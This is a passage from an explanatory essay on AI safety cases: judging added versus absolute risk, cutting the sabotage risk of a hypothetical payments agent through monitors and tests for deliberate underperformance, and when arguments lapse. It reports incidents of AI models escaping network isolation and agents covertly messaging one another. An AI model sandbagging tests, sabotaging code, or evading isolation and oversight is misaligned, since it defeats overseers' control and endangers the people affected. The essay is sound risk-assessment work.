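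The argument for judging a model by the risk it adds is that withholding it would still leave the world's risk at 2%, and customers might move to a less careful developer. However, small additions accumulate. If 20 developers in turn each add 0.05 percentage points, the risk rises by one percentage point, ten times the limit, even though each release passes. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

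The judgment depends heavily on the baseline the model is compared with. In Jackson and colleagues' survey of company thresholds for cyberattacks, Amazon sets its threshold at material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". That baseline rises with every public release, including Amazon's own. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline constant, but the comparison gets harder to test as fewer people work without newer tools.

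Added risk is also hard to measure when it is small. Nobody can estimate risks of 2% and 2.05% well enough to be confident of the difference, so the claim that a model adds little risk usually rests on its similarity to existing models. The models have to be similar in safeguards and access as well as ability.

The existence of similar models elsewhere does not justify the payments company's risk. If the company keeps its agent away from the settlement code, no rival's agent will edit the code instead, so nearly all of the 2% is added risk. Added risk alone is misleading when the company upgrades its agent. If last year's agent already carries a 2% risk and this year's carries 2.05%, the upgrade adds almost no risk, but both agents are over the limit. The directors should apply their limit to absolute risk and use added risk to compare the options, including having no agent on the settlement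 code.

### Three ways to bring the risk down

The company could withdraw the agent's permission to edit the settlement code and any program that the code relies on. Suppose engineers try hard to get around the restriction, then estimate a 1% chance that the agent could still reach the code, whether or not it held back in earlier tests.

People could add a check that fails for different reasons than the other tests do, such as a program outside the agent's reach that compares payments with debts every few minutes and halts settlement when they differ. Suppose this program misses 10% of harmful changes, however skilled the agent is. A second AI reviewer might also miss 10% in testing. But if the company tested it on faults the agent had written, the reviewer would share the weakness of the other tests. If the agent held back when writing those faults, the reviewer might actually miss 80% of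 harmful changes.

The two estimates differ because the agent may have held back, and the company could test for that directly. For example, it could train a copy of the agent on worked examples of hidden faults and look for a sudden jump in skill. Suppose this test would expose 80% of agents that had held back and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the chance that the earlier test results were misleading from 5% to about 1%.

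| Change | Yearly risk of sabotage | Within the limit of 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | No |
| Second AI reviewer with the same weakness | 1.6% | No |
| Clean result on the separating test | 0.43% | No |
| Independent check | 0.2% | No |
| Independent check and clean result | 1 in 2,300 | Yes |
| Access removed | 1 in 3,900 | Yes |

Removing access lowers the sabotage risk most, but the company loses most of the agent's help with settlement. To keep that help, it needs both the independent check and a clean test.

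Unlike the other measures, the test doesn't make anything safer by itself. It has a 4% chance of an alarm, which would raise the risk estimate to 41%, and a 96% chance of a clean result, which would lower it to 0.43%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 2%. The test reduces the risk only if the company would act on an alarm, so the directors should decide how they would respond to one before they pay for the test.

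The ranking can change once the company considers the whole tree. Removing the agent's access doesn't stop a dishonest engineer who has their own access, while a check that halts losses works against every route it can detect. If the routes that don't need the agent's access add up to more than about 0.2% a year, the check lowers the total more than removing access does. The company would then need both measures, because either alone would leave the total over the limit.

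The directors also have to allow for other flaws in the argument. A 5% chance of such a flaw, with a 2% risk if there is one, uses up the entire allowance of one in 1,000. More tests of the agent would do little to reduce this risk, but the independent check would help because it can stop losses even if the argument is wrong. If the check reduced the 2% to 0.2%, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in 10,000 to the total risk. Removing access as well would bring the sabotage estimate to about one in 8,000, which leaves a reasonable margin for the other routes.

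### When the argument should lapse

A safety argument describes a particular model with particular permissions and safeguards, and all of these change. The writer should therefore state in advance what would invalidate the argument.

| Event | What stops being reliable | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Every test of the old one | The supplier replaces the agent with a stronger version |
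| New tools or permissions | The access estimate | The agent can now edit the currency-conversion program |
| A failed safeguard | The oversight estimate | The independent check has not run for a week |
| An incident | The estimate for whichever link it tested | An agent at another company gets around a release check |
| A saturated test | The claim that the model lacks a skill | The agent solves every hidden-fault task |

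The incident can happen at another company. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists serious incidents and near misses involving similar models among the possible reasons for a developer to reassess its safety framework. Near misses are particularly useful because they reveal a failed safeguard before anyone is harmed.

OpenAI's arguments met several of these conditions in 2026. In July, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model got out through an internal service for fetching software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also used this service as a message board, so a single service undermined both separations. OpenAI's *Pacing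 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the incident together with early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

The replacement safeguards also partly failed soon afterward. On September 20, an agent in training used a misconfigured name-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added blocks in two independent layers. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but an argument about oversight also has to cover the time people take to decide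 to give that order.

An argument can expire even when everything goes to plan. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, since it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. The argument from isolation then no longer applies, so the company needs better evidence about the model's propensity to cause harm.

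Some changes, such as reviewers reading a little less carefully each month, are too gradual to trigger a new review of the argument. A fixed expiry date deals with these. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and sooner if a serious incident, further training or a new use undermines the basis for accepting the risk. It also promises to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development, and DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only four months.

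The argument should also include a plan for what happens while people review it. Suppose the payments company's review takes six weeks, the agent keeps its access during that time, and the true risk is 2% a year. The risk over those weeks is about 0.23%, which is more than the company allows for two years. It is safer to withdraw the access first and restore it if the new argument succeeds.

### What the EU Code and OpenAI's safety cases require

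The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms specific to such models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may use other suitable methods. The rules took effect in August 2025 and are enforceable from August 2026.

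The Code explicitly requires companies that sign it to model each systemic risk. They must also gather outside information, evaluate the AI model, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must complete this process at least before putting a model on the market.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must describe and justify them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement to define measurable risk tiers in advance, because it leaves companies less discretion just before a release. But the tiers describe model capabilities, so a model could stay in the same tier even if its access grew or its oversight weakened.

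OpenAI's commitment to safety cases is newer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". The company said structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but thought it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety review that a model and its safeguards must pass before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient.

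Neither the Code nor OpenAI prescribes how to combine the evidence. The Code often calls for at least state-of-the-art methods and leaves the choice to companies. OpenAI describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one breaks, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. The design is sound, but a reviewer can't tell from it how likely the layers are to fail together. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold using test results and "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

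Such a judgement can allow for a shared cause that a simple formula would miss, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. One developer could report a risk of one in 10,000 for the payments agent and another could report 2%, and both could truthfully say they had modelled and estimated the risk. It would help if either scheme also required developers to name the main shared causes and show the estimate with and without them.

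### Questions for a reviewer

1. What harm, use and period does the argument cover, and what decision depends on it?
2. Has anyone outside the team drawn up a separate list of pathways, and what did the team's own list miss?
3. Could the harm happen without the link that the argument relies on most?
4. How often would a dangerous model have produced the same test results?
5. Did each team estimate its link on the assumption that the earlier links hold?
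6. What single fact, setting or person could make several links hold or several safeguards fail, and what is the estimate in that case?
7. Which figures come from records and which from judgement, and which of them could move the total across the limit?
8. Who set the limit, did they set it before seeing the estimate, and does it cover all routes together, including unlisted ones?
9. Does the limit apply to absolute or added risk, and if added, what is the baseline?
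10. Which defeaters remain open, and what evidence could the reviewers not see?
11. What would end the argument, who is watching for it, and what may the model do during the review?
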